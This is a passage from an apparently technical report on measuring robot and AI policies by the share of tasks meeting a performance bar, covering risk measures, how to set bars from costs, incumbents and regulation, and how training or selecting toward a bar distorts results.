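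They add two more properties to the four. The deposit for two robots whose losses always rise and fall together should be exactly the sum of their separate deposits, and two robots with the same distribution of losses should need the same deposit. The measures that satisfy all six properties are the weighted mixtures of tail averages, including the average and the worst case as extremes.

Their example against VaR has two controllers. The first costs 1, 2 or 3 units with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion units with the same probabilities. The VaR at the 30% level is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR would choose the second and accept a 20% chance of a catastrophe. A cost limit of 1.995 would lead to the same choice. But with a limit of 5, the first controller always passes and the second fails 20% of the time, so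 a user of S(B) can avoid the error by choosing a better limit.

In their example, the threshold probability does better than mean-variance scores, which add a multiple of the variance to the average cost. Across four equally likely situations, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 units and another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but it gets the worse score, 3.75 against 3.44, because its costs are more spread out. This can't happen with S(B), because a controller that never costs more than another meets any limit at least as often.

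Majumdar and Pavone admit that subadditivity may not fit every application. A humanoid robot might be penalized both for leaning over and for looking away from its target. It can't stay upright and watch the target separately, so it isn't clear what the sum of the separate risks would mean. A similar doubt applies to a buyer with one robot on one floor, who has no second site to offset a loss.

### In defence of counting

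The two-site example is a problem for VaR but much less of one for R(B). As with several bars on one task, the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, and here it is 7.84% against 8%. Problems arise when someone records each 4% as a "pass" and then combines the passes. An owner who needs both sites to work should set the limit for the pair. An owner who can tolerate one bad site should use the expected number of failures, which is still 4% of sites.

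A share of tasks is also easy to understand and check. "The robot is good enough on 95% of floors" needs no explanation beyond what "good enough" means, and anyone with the test results can count the floors. It suits requirements that are already pass-or-fail, such as a licence condition or a minimum in a contract. Majumdar and Pavone consider limits on a probability suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but object to using them where costs cover a wide range.

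Tail averages need a scale on which differences in performance have a definite meaning. Suppose the four worst tasks out of 100 have success probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 under one policy and 0.55 each under another. The first policy looks better on the worst-4% average, with 0.6 against 0.55. But if the robot retries until it succeeds, the expected number of attempts at a task is one divided by its success probability. Averaged over the four tasks, this is 1.88 for the first policy and 1.82 for the second, so the second looks better. Requiring a success probability of at least 0.5 is the same as requiring at most two expected attempts, so on either scale the first policy fails on two tasks and the second on none. The agency in Majumdar and Pavone's argument avoids the difficulty with averages by expressing every cost in money, but few robot designers could do this precisely.

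Extreme scores don't dominate an estimate of S(B). If one of C's five weak tasks drops from 0.85 to 0 in a test, the worst-5% average falls from 0.85 to 0.68 and S(0.9) doesn't change. Vincent and colleagues show that a guarantee on the tail average or the mean needs a prior limit on how bad a result can be, since a very rare but extremely bad result could otherwise invalidate it, while a guarantee on the quantile needs no such limit. Even with that limit, their formulas require at least 600 samples for a useful bound on the worst-5% average with 95% confidence, compared with only 59 for the 5% quantile. These figures would apply to tasks if the tester knew J exactly on each one.

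The measure is stable because it leaves out the information that critics of the threshold want to include. This is an advantage if the extreme score came from a fault in the test, but a serious weakness if it was a real failure.

Shares are also easier to combine across groups. If a policy reaches the bar on at least 95% of tasks in every region, it does so overall. A tail average, however, can be lower overall than in any single region. Suppose J is 0.9 on every task in the north, while in the south it is 0.5 on 1% of tasks and 1 on the rest. The worst-5% average is 0.9 in each region, but if the regions are equally common, the overall figure is 0.86, because the worst 5% of all tasks includes the south's 0.5s and otherwise consists of the north's 0.9s. Majumdar and Pavone give an example of the same effect over time, in which a tail-average limit holds from every state after the first step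 but not from the start.

### Reporting more than one number

The whole curve of S shows most of what its value at a single bar misses. C's curve is at least as high as D's at every bar, and five points higher for bars above 0 and up to 0.85, so C dominates D. E's curve is five points higher than D's for bars above 0 and up to 0.89, and one point lower from there to 0.95. A buyer who sees both curves is unlikely to choose D over E for that one point.

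A contract usually needs a few numbers instead of a curve, and the simplest addition is a second, lower bar. Suppose the buyer requires 0.9 on at least 94% of tasks and 0.8 on at least 99%. C and E pass, and D fails because it reaches 0.8 on only 95%. The two bars also give a rough guarantee about the tail. Of the worst five tasks in 100, at most one can be below 0.8, so even if that task scores 0, the worst-5% average is at least 4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.64. The buyer only has to count the tasks that meet each bar, and doesn't have to decide how much worse 0.3 is than 0.6.

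If the scale does have a definite meaning, reporting a tail average beside S(B) gives more information. Rockafellar and Uryasev recommend routinely calculating the buffered probability alongside the ordinary one for the same reason. One could also report the average shortfall below the bar, which Agarwal and colleagues call the optimality gap. It is 0.0025 for C, 0.045 for D and 0.0006 for E.

The mean performance on failing tasks is a poor choice for the second number because it can rise when a policy gets worse. If D's performance on ten of its good tasks dropped from 0.95 to 0.89, this mean would rise from 0 to 0.59. The worst-5% average would stay at 0, because it always covers the same share of tasks.

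## How the bar is set: success rates, minimum returns and resource limits

A buyer might require a warehouse robot to deliver at least 70 parcels a shift on at least 95% of floors, and ask for test results that establish this with 99% confidence. The bar B is 70 parcels and applies to each floor. The tolerated risk ε is 5%, the largest acceptable share of floors on which the robot misses the bar. The confidence 1 − δ is 99% and applies to the test, so a policy that misses the bar on more than 5% of floors has at most a δ = 1% chance of passing.

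When J is a probability of success, all three numbers are percentages and are easy to confuse. Calling a drone "95% reliable" could mean that 95% of its flights succeed in any weather, that it is good enough on 95% of days, or that the test behind the claim gives a correct bound 95% of the time.

### Who should choose each number

| Number | What it limits | Who should choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, B | Poor performance on one task | The people who depend on the policy there, such as the manager of a warehouse floor |
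| Tolerated risk, ε | Tasks on which the policy isn't good enough | Whoever answers for all the tasks together, such as a fleet owner or a regulator |
| Confidence, 1 − δ | Misleading test results | Whoever has to act on the test, such as a licensing authority |

Sellers know the most about what the policy can do, but they gain from a low bar, a high tolerated risk and a lenient test. Buyers will need sellers' advice on what is achievable, but shouldn't let them choose the numbers.

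In the 2026 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues let the user choose the threshold B, such as a required success probability, a minimum acceptable return or a level of resource efficiency. They expect safety requirements to determine δ, which they set to 1% in their own experiments. The test data then determine ε, and the user has to decide whether it is small enough.

Schnitzer and colleagues also mention a user-specified level in the earlier drone paper, but their theorems derive the bar from the test results, after the user has disregarded some of the worst. With 300 test environments and 99% confidence, the certified risk is 2.7% if the user disregards none, 5.2% for five and 7.5% for ten. A user who tolerates a risk of 6% could disregard five, but would have to accept whatever bar the remaining results gave. That bar may be useless, like the 0.0002 probability of success for one of their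 vehicle policies. Choosing a bar after seeing the results has other dangers, so it is safer to work out B from the application before the test.

### From the cost of a failure

Suppose each successful rollout gains g and each failure costs c. On a task with success probability J, the expected gain per rollout is gJ − c(1 − J). This is at least zero when

J ≥ c / (g + c)

With g = 1 and c = 9, the break-even bar is 0.9. The bar depends only on the ratio of c to g. It is 0.5 if a failure loses as much as a success gains, and 0.99 if a failure loses 99 times as much.

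The formula compares using the policy with doing nothing. If another way to do the job is worth v per attempt, the bar rises to (v + c) / (g + c). With v = 0.5, the bar goes from 0.9 to 0.95.

Safeguards lower the success rate a policy needs. Suppose a reviewer costs 0.2 per attempt and catches 80% of failures before they do harm. The average loss from a failure then falls from 9 to 1.8, and the policy breaks even when J − 1.8(1 − J) − 0.2 = 0, or J = 0.71. A company that sets a bar of 0.9 and then adds the reviewer is probably requiring a higher success rate than it needs.

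The same reasoning works for returns. If a robot costs $35 a shift and each parcel it delivers saves 50 cents of labour, it breaks even at 70 parcels.

Buyers often know c only roughly. A buyer who thinks a failure loses between 4 and 19 times what a success gains has a bar between 0.8 and 0.95, and should look at the curve of S over that whole range. The value of c may also differ between tasks. A wrong delivery could do much more harm in a hospital than in a shoe warehouse, in which case the two need separate bars.

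A policy exactly at the break-even bar earns nothing, so most buyers will want a somewhat higher bar. An owner of many sites who cares only about total profit should still use the average return.

### From the incumbent

A natural bar is the performance of the person or older system that already does the job. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an algorithm that uses recorded data to look for a better policy than the current one. The user chooses a performance floor and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. If it finds no policy that passes, it returns none.

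Thomas and colleagues set the floor to the estimated performance of the existing policy, and δ to 5%, in all their experiments. The experiments covered a small grid world, a simulated car that has to get out of a valley, and the choice of advertisements for visitors to a company's website. They consider this floor appropriate for persuading a cautious user to let an algorithm tune a fixed policy, because the user can be confident that performance won't fall. They add that the user could raise the floor after each improvement.

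Their method has no ε, because it measures the mean return in one environment. In the advertising example, a new policy could pass while doing worse than the old one for a third of visitors, as long as its gains for the rest were large enough. If each group of visitors counted as a task, the user could instead require the new policy to match or beat the old one for at least 95% of groups.

An incumbent's measured performance is also an estimate. Suppose porters average 70 parcels per shift over 25 shifts, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error of that average is 3 parcels, so the porters' true mean could easily be 65 or 75. Recording more shifts reduces this error, and this is usually easy because the porters are working anyway.

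The bar could also differ considerably depending on which incumbent the user chooses. Accident statistics for human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so matching the average driver is easier than matching a careful one. UN News (2026) reports that a new United Nations regulation on automated driving requires performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, defines an "unreasonable risk" as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers are to take account of accident data and of how "competently and carefully driven" vehicles perform, where such data exist.

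The bar may also have to be higher than the incumbent's performance. Guidance on the EU regulation from the JRC, the Commission's research service, allows manufacturers to consider that the public is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones. It also suggests tightening the criteria over time. This makes sense if technology improves, since every new vehicle would otherwise easily pass a bar based on the drivers of 2022.

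### From a chain of steps

Sometimes a policy does only one part of a longer job, and its bar follows from what the whole job requires. If a job has k steps, all of which must succeed, and the overall success probability must be P, then equally reliable steps each need

P^(1/k)

For a ten-step task to succeed 90% of the time, each step needs a success rate of 0.9^0.1, or about 98.95%. If each step succeeded only 90% of the time, the whole task would succeed about 35% of the time. With 100 steps, each step needs a success rate of about 99.895% to keep the overall rate at 90%.

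The formula is exact if each step's success rate is measured only on attempts that reached that step. A tester who measures the steps separately has to assume that their failures are independent. Limiting each of the ten steps to a 1% failure rate avoids this assumption, because the overall failure rate can't exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates, which is at most 10%.

The steps don't have to share the allowance equally. If one step is hard and can only reach 0.95, the other nine need about 0.994 each. A designer can often gain more by allowing retries. Suppose the system always detects a failed step and can retry it once, with the same independent chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, so a success rate of 0.898 per attempt is enough to reach 0.9895 per step. If the second attempt tends to fail for the same reason as the first, the retry helps much less.

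The calculation also works for backup systems, which fail only if every part fails at once. The JRC accepts this way of dividing a limit on a driverless vehicle's risk into limits on its parts, which the manufacturer can test separately. If a car may miss one pedestrian in a million and has two independent sensors, either of which can detect a pedestrian on its own, each sensor may miss one in a thousand. But if fog blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the car misses at least 100 pedestrians in a million, even if each sensor meets its own limit. The JRC therefore requires some degree of statistical independence between the parts.

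### How many tasks may fail

Weighing gains against losses also limits ε. If a site that passes gains 1 over the whole deployment and a site that fails loses 19, the expected gain is S(B) − 19(1 − S(B)). This is positive only if S(B) is above 0.95, so ε must be less than 5%.

A site just below a break-even bar loses almost nothing from its daily operation, so a cost of 19 must come from something that happens when the policy misses the bar, such as a cancelled contract or the removal of the robots. If the buyer can end a trial after a month and limit the loss to 4, S(B) only has to be above 0.8.

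The number of failures the owner can handle can also set the limit. Suppose a firm has 300 warehouses and a service team that can rescue three failing sites. It needs an ε of 1%, which would mean three failing sites on average, whereas 5% would mean 15. Even at 1%, more than three sites would often fail by chance, so a careful firm would choose a smaller ε or hire a bigger team.

If a failing site harms people other than its owner, the ε the owner calculates will be too high. A delivery company loses little when its drones are noisy over one village, but the villagers have to live with the noise. A regulator or the people affected should decide how many such places are acceptable, if any.

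The choice of δ depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do and on how many unsuitable policies are likely to apply. Suppose 1,000 unsuitable policies and 10 suitable ones apply for a licence. With δ at 1%, up to 10 unsuitable policies would pass on average. Even if every suitable policy passes, half the licensed policies could be unsuitable. An authority that expects many unsuitable applicants therefore needs a much smaller δ, although reducing either δ or ε requires more testing.

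Adding a safety margin to all three numbers can be wasteful. Suppose a buyer calculates a bar of 0.9 and an ε of 5%, then asks for 0.95 and 1% to be safe. A policy with J = 0.94 on every task would meet the original bar on all of them but the stricter bar on none. If the buyer is unsure how bad a failure would be, it is better to add the margin to B and leave ε unchanged.

### Accident rates for driverless vehicles

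EU law leaves much of the choice of acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, but the approval authority still has to accept the manufacturer's case. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests an "indicative" overall criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle creates no unreasonable risk. The JRC lists injury rates, collision rates and impact energy as possible alternatives.

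A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one death in ten million hours. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day, they would cause a death about every 22 months on average.

This is an average rate, so it can hide dangerous places, as average return can. Suppose a fleet spends 90% of its hours in one city, with 0.5 deaths per ten million hours, and 10% in another, with 5.5 deaths per ten million hours. The overall rate is one death per ten million hours, so the fleet meets the criterion even though the rate in the second city is more than five times the limit. If each city is a task and must meet the limit separately, the fleet passes in one city out of two.

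The choice of weights strongly affects the result. When manufacturers estimate the risk by simulating traffic scenarios, the JRC requires them to weight each scenario by how often it occurs in the conditions where the vehicle will operate, which in this report's terms means estimating the task distribution. The JRC also points out that, besides producing the global figure, the calculation lets the authority see which scenarios carry the most risk.

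The same regulation sets fixed limits for particular situations, with no allowed failure rate. In towns and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the limit comes from the physics of braking. The time to collision is how long it would take the two vehicles to meet if neither changed speed. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash if this time is above

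v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the maximum deceleration, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. For vehicles with standing passengers, who could fall if the driver braked hard, β is only 2.4 m/s² and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. The bar therefore differs between tasks according to what a vehicle could reasonably do in each.

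The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these systems. The car must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path, and may not exceed 30 km/h. Such a strict bar is more realistic in a car park than on a motorway, because a slow car can stop in a short distance. The amendment leaves the older footnote on deaths per hour unchanged.

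The new UN rules rely less on numbers. According to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told a March 2026 meeting that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. This avoids a bar that soon becomes outdated, but someone still has to decide what a competent driver would have achieved in each situation.

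### Response times and error budgets

Engineers who run online services set service-level objectives, which are targets for some measure of the service. A target often combines a limit with the share of cases that must meet it. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google engineers, gives the example that 99% of a certain kind of request should finish in less than 100 milliseconds. The time limit is the bar, set here as a maximum, and the tolerated risk of missing it is 1%.

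Here the engineers count requests, which are single rollouts. Suppose one large customer sends 99% of the requests, all fast, and a small customer sends the other 1%, all slow. The service still meets its objective. If each customer is a task and J is the share of that customer's requests that finish in time, a bar of 0.99 gives S(B) = 1/2. A company that sells to many small customers should probably track both S(B) and the overall share of fast requests.

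The same book recommends setting several limits if the spread of response times matters, such as 90% of requests within 1 millisecond, 99% within 10 and 99.9% within 100. These are three points on the curve of S. It also advises engineers to start from what users care about instead of what is easy to measure, and not to choose a target just because the service currently meets it. For example, if a service responds in 20 milliseconds but users don't notice delays below 100, setting the bar at 20 adds work without helping them.

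An error budget is the amount of failure that the objective allows. With an objective of 99.9% and ten million requests a month, the budget is 10,000 failed requests. Developers can use it up by releasing new features, which sometimes cause faults. Once it is gone, they stop releasing until the service is reliable enough again. Because ε is then an allowance they may use in full, they have no reason to push failures far below it.

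The engineers also use costs to set the objective. In one of their examples, a service earns $1 million and its revenue is proportional to its availability. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is then worth $900, and isn't worthwhile if it costs more. This method works when the harm is lost sales, but it would leave out most of the harm if the service handled emergency calls.

### Power cuts by the hour and by the megawatt-hour

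To decide how many power stations to keep for cold, windless evenings when demand is high, electricity planners often use the loss-of-load expectation, the average number of hours a year in which the available supply can't cover demand. In 2013 the British government adopted a limit of three hours a year. If each hour is a task and the bar is that supply at least equals demand, the limit corresponds to ε = 3/8,760, or about 0.03%.

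The limit came from a break-even calculation. The government estimated that an extra kilowatt of capacity cost about £47 a year and that consumers would lose about £17 for each kilowatt-hour they went without. The extra capacity is worth paying for only if it prevents shortages for more than about 2.8 hours a year (47/17), which the government rounded to three.

Counting hours doesn't measure how large the shortages are. A three-hour shortage gives the same loss-of-load figure whether supply is 100 or 2,000 megawatts short, though consumers lose 300 megawatt-hours in the first case and 6,000 in the second. Planners therefore also calculate the expected unserved energy, the average amount of electricity that consumers want but don't get. It is closely related to the average shortfall below the bar.

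The three hours are also an average over possible years. One system could be short for three hours every year, and another for 30 hours in one year out of ten and not at all in the other nine. If each year is a task and the bar is at most three hours of shortage, S(B) is 1 for the first system and 0.9 for the second. The difference would matter a lot to a hospital deciding how much fuel to store for its generators.

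### Returns in units that people can judge

A minimum return is useful only if someone can interpret it. In their 2026 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues test simulated robots called Cheetah and Walker, whose returns run from 0 to 1,000. In the standard version of Cheetah, the reward at each of 1,000 steps is proportional to forward speed, up to a maximum of 1 at ten metres a second. A minimum return of 600 therefore requires an average speed of at least six metres a second, provided the robot never goes faster than ten. Walker's reward also depends on posture, so the same return doesn't correspond to a single speed.

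An average return can be ambiguous even in a simple environment. In the grid world of Thomas and colleagues, the agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches the far corner, and a rollout stops after ten steps. An average return of −8 could mean that the agent always arrives in eight steps, or that it arrives in six steps half the time and never arrives otherwise. Thomas and colleagues then rescale returns to between 0 and 1. If the original range is −10 to 0, an average of −8 becomes 0.2, which is even harder for an operator to interpret.

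Designers often combine several aims in one reward. If a robot gets 1 for each parcel and loses 5 for each collision, a return of 70 could come from 70 parcels with no collisions or from 120 parcels with ten. An operator who would accept only the first outcome should set separate bars for parcels and collisions, or use a penalty that reflects the harm a collision does.

Changing the reward can also change the meaning of an existing bar. For endless rollouts with negative rewards, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest adding a constant to every reward so that none is below zero, because their method needs a score that can't fall later in the rollout. With a discount factor γ, adding 1 at every step raises every return by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A bar of 20 then has to become 120. If it stayed at 20, every policy that earned at least −80 on the old scale would pass.

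It is safest to choose the bar in units such as parcels, minutes or dollars, and then convert it to the reward scale. If no conversion exists, the tester can record that quantity during each rollout and apply the bar to it directly, because the policy doesn't have to be trained on the score the buyer uses to judge it.

### What a required success rate does to a headline

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate in May 2026, but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks,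 so the 50% figure is only a lower limit.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the time humans need. If the curve passes through exactly 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%, it can be extended to higher success rates.

| Cost of a failure, relative to the gain from a success | Break-even success rate | Time horizon |
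|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16 hours |
| 4 | 80% | 3 hours |
| 9 | 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 99 | 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, not METR's results. Their horizons would be even shorter if the true 50% horizon were above 16 hours and the 80% horizon were still 3 hours, because the curve would be flatter. The 99% figure is especially doubtful, since a few faulty or ambiguous tasks could determine it. But the general effect is large. The 16-hour headline figure is right for someone who loses as much from a failure as they gain from a success, but far too high for someone who loses nine times as much.

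A time horizon is the task length at which a model has a given success rate, while S(B) is the share of tasks on which it meets a given bar B. The two would be closely related if success depended only on task length. In that case, if a model had an 80% time horizon of three hours, S(0.8) would be 0.9 for a company with 90% of its tasks under three hours and 0.4 for a company with only 40% under three hours.

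Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks is only an average. S(0.8) for tasks of that length could be 1 if the model succeeds 80% of the time on every task, or about 0.05 if it always succeeds on a few and just misses 80% on the rest. Eight attempts at each task are too few to tell these cases apart reliably. On a task where the model's true success rate is exactly 80%, it would succeed in at least seven of the eight attempts, and so appear to reach the bar, only about half the time.

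## Effects of training, selecting and reporting by a bar

Suppose a buyer requires a warehouse robot to deliver 70 parcels a shift on 95% of floors. Sellers will train policies to meet that requirement and advertise the ones that do. This can raise S(70) without making the robot any better for someone who also cares how far it exceeds or falls short of 70 parcels.

### Bold play

A gambler with a fixed target is the simplest example. The player has 50 units and needs 100. Each bet is at even money, so the player wins or loses the amount staked, and the chance of winning is 0.45. Staking everything at once gives a 0.45 chance of reaching 100. If the player bets one unit at a time instead, the money goes up or down by one until it reaches 0 or 100, a process that *Timid Play*, on the Random website, treats as a random walk. The chance of success is then

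1 / (1 + (0.55/0.45)^50) ≈ 0.00004

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 100 | Mean final amount |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
| No bets | 0 | 50 |

The player loses an average of 0.1 units per unit staked. A single bet of 50 costs 5 units on average, while betting one unit at a time takes about 500 bets and costs nearly all 50. Not playing gives the highest mean but no chance of success.

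Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this problem and proposed a strategy called bold play. The player always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With 75 units and a target of 100, the player would stake 25. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* explains that Dubins and Savage showed this maximises the chance of reaching the target whenever the chance of winning a bet is below one half. Shepp (2009) adds that other strategies can do equally well. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) shows that bold play can stop being optimal if the casino limits stakes to certain values between a quarter and a third of the target.

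Taking a large risk can improve the chance of reaching a target when a safer course would probably miss it, but it doesn't always help. If the chance of winning each bet were 0.55, unit bets would reach the target with probability 0.99996, and a single bet of 50 would reach it with probability 0.55.

The gambling may also be sensible. In Shepp's version, the mafia will kill the player unless the player repays a debt in full. Fifty units are worth nothing to this player, so a 45% chance of survival is the best available. The same strategy would be foolish for someone who could live on 50 units and merely wanted 100.

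### Planning for a target return

When a planner maximises the chance of reaching a target return, the best action can depend on the amount still needed as well as on the current state. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) includes this amount in the state and subtracts each reward from it as the rollout proceeds. The probability of missing the target then becomes an ordinary expected total, which the planner can minimise using Bellman equations. This makes the problem larger, because it requires a separate copy of each state for every amount that might remain.

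For example, suppose a warehouse robot has an hour left in its shift. A steady route will deliver 8 parcels. A crowded shortcut will deliver 15 with probability 0.4 and otherwise none, for an average of 6. If the robot needs 1 to 8 more parcels to reach its target, the planner picks the steady route. If it needs 9 to 15, the planner picks the shortcut. If it needs more than 15, or has already reached the target, every action is equally good, including standing still. Using the average return to break ties would stop the robot from idling, but it would still take the shortcut when it needed 9.

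*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) presents a similar method for reaching a set of target states before entering a "cemetery set", from which there is no return. Its listed applications include retirement funds and insurers' risk of ruin. The drone that must reach its target zone without hitting an obstacle is also a problem of this kind. Maximizing the drone's chance of success on a task doesn't conflict with maximizing its average score, because the two are the same quantity.

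*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows how much average return a risk-seeking planner may give up. Its objective is the mean over the best share of outcomes, rather than the probability of reaching a target. In one grid world, the riskiest path returns about 4.48 with probability 1/8 and nothing with probability 1/8. Its average return is about 2.24, while the highest available is 2.99. When the objective covered only the best 10% of outcomes or less, the agent took the maximum risk. A planner with a target of 4.4 would choose the same path, because safer paths have lower best-case returns, and would give up a quarter of the average return for a 1/8 chance of success.

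### Gambling on the task

S(B) removes part of this problem. J averages over luck within a task, so a lucky rollout doesn't turn a failing task into a passing one. If J is the player's mean final amount, bold play gives 45 and not playing gives 50, so neither reaches a bar of 100.

But a policy can still gamble on which task it will meet. Suppose a careful policy has a success probability of 0.85 on every task. Another relies on a guess about the layout, and succeeds 95% of the time on the 60% of tasks where the guess is right and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average of 0.61. At a bar of 0.8, the careful policy meets the bar on every task and the guessing policy meets it on 60% of them. At a bar of 0.9, the careful policy meets it on none, while the guessing policy still meets it on 60%. Raising the bar from 0.8 to 0.9 for safety would therefore make a developer who maximises S(B)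 choose the more dangerous policy.

The natural remedy is to limit how severe failures can be. A buyer could also require a success probability of at least 0.5 on 99% of tasks, which would exclude the guessing policy. At a bar of 0.9, this leaves the buyer with no acceptable policy, but knowing that is more useful than knowing a share of 0.6.

Adding a floor lowers the chance of reaching the target. If the gambler must never have less than 25 units, the best strategy is bold play with the money above the floor, which reaches 100 with probability 0.27, compared with 0.45 without the floor. The gambler ends with about 45 units on average, still less than the 50 from not playing. A floor therefore limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to gamble with everything above it. The buyer also has to choose where to set the floor.

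### Effort near the bar

Schools provide evidence of how people respond to a threshold. The No Child Left Behind Act, an American law that took effect in 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a standard of proficiency. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied its introduction in Chicago's public schools, along with similar reforms the district made in 1996. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the achievement distribution, but not for the least academically advantaged.

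The standard was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, which helps separate the effect of the threshold from a general improvement in teaching. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that teachers probably shifted their effort towards pupils near the current standard. Test scores are only indirect evidence of effort, and other research on who gains from such targets has had mixed findings. The results also concern teachers, who know where the standard is and can decide whom to help. For a policy, the developers make the comparable decisions when they choose which failures to investigate and which tasks to train on.

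A training algorithm can produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. Since S(B) is hard to optimise directly, a developer might replace each task's jump from 0 to 1 at the bar with a steep S-shaped curve:

score on a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(J − B)/h))

The width h controls how steep the curve is. With B = 0.9 and h = 0.02, a small improvement on a task at 0.9 raises the score about 38 times as much as the same improvement on a task at 0.8. For a task at 0.3, the effect is practically zero. The algorithm therefore learns mostly from tasks near the bar. A larger h lets it learn from a wider range of tasks but makes the score a poorer approximation to S(B).

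Suppose a policy has J = 0.98 on 60 tasks, 0.88 on 30 and 0.30 on 10. Its average is 0.882, and S(B) is 60% at a bar of 0.9. Further training then lowers the first group to exactly 0.90, raises the second to exactly 0.90 and leaves the 10 worst tasks unchanged. S(B) rises to 90%, but the average falls to 0.84 because the loss of 0.08 on 60 tasks outweighs the gain of 0.02 on 30.

A buyer whose contract depends on 0.90 should prefer the new policy. For other buyers, a floor below 0.90 would draw some effort to the worst tasks, though it could also create a second cluster just above the floor. Publishing the whole curve would make the cluster at 0.90 obvious, because the share of tasks reaching a given score falls from 90% to 0 just above that level.

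### Held-out tasks

Developers can also get a policy to reach the bar on individual test tasks by fitting it to their quirks, such as an awkward corner on one test floor. Selecting the best of several policies has a similar effect, even without further training. Suppose 20 policies each reach the bar on 80% of all tasks, and a developer tests each one on a separate set of 100 tasks. The best observed share will be about 87% on average by chance alone, so reporting it overstates the policy's true share by about seven points.

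The remedy is to hold out some tasks until training and selection are over. On new tasks from the same distribution, the selected policy's expected share would be 80% again. The held-out tasks must be new floors rather than more shifts on the old ones.

Testing on held-out tasks doesn't prevent gambling or the neglect of hopeless tasks. If the guess about the layout is right on 60% of all floors, it will probably be right on about 60% of the held-out floors too. A held-out set can also be used only a limited number of times. If the developer tests 20 policies on it and keeps the best, the result will again overstate that policy's performance.

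### How the bar changes the size of a difference

Suppose two policies' results each follow a bell curve across floors, with a standard deviation of 10 parcels. One policy averages 72.5 parcels and the other 67.5, a difference of half a standard deviation.

| Bar | S(B), better policy | S(B), other policy | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.78% | 95.99% | 2.8 |
| 60 | 89.44% | 77.34% | 12.1 |
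| 70 | 59.87% | 40.13% | 19.7 |
| 80 | 22.66% | 10.56% | 12.1 |
| 90 | 4.01% | 1.22% | 2.8 |

The better policy leads at every bar, but its lead is 19.7 points with the bar midway between the averages and only 2.8 points with the bar two standard deviations higher. The ratio between the policies also changes with the bar. The better policy reaches a bar of 90 on more than three times as many floors as the other policy, but reaches a bar of 50 on only 3% more.

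Changes over time are even easier to misread. Suppose the bar is at 80 and both policies improve by 10 parcels on every floor, and later by another 20. The difference between their probabilities of falling below the bar grows from 12.1 points to 19.7 and then shrinks to 2.8. Someone who saw only these figures might think the weaker policy had fallen behind and then caught up, although it was always five parcels worse.

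Ho (2008) shows in *The problem with "proficiency"* that the percentage of pupils who are proficient can misrepresent trends, gaps between groups and whether those gaps are closing. These distortions are hard to correct without other data, so he recommends looking at the whole distribution of scores. In models that predict whether pupils are on track to become proficient, plausible changes to the cut-off can alter the percentage on track by more than 20 percentage points.

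Publishing the whole curve solves most of this problem. For the two warehouse policies, the vertical distance between the curves changes with the bar, but the horizontal distance is five parcels at every height, so a reader can see that one policy is five parcels better. The curve still doesn't show which tasks a policy fails, and the horizontal distance is hard to interpret if the units have no clear meaning. Contest organisers also still need a bar, or some other way to reduce the curve to one number, to pick a winner.

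### Sudden jumps in language models

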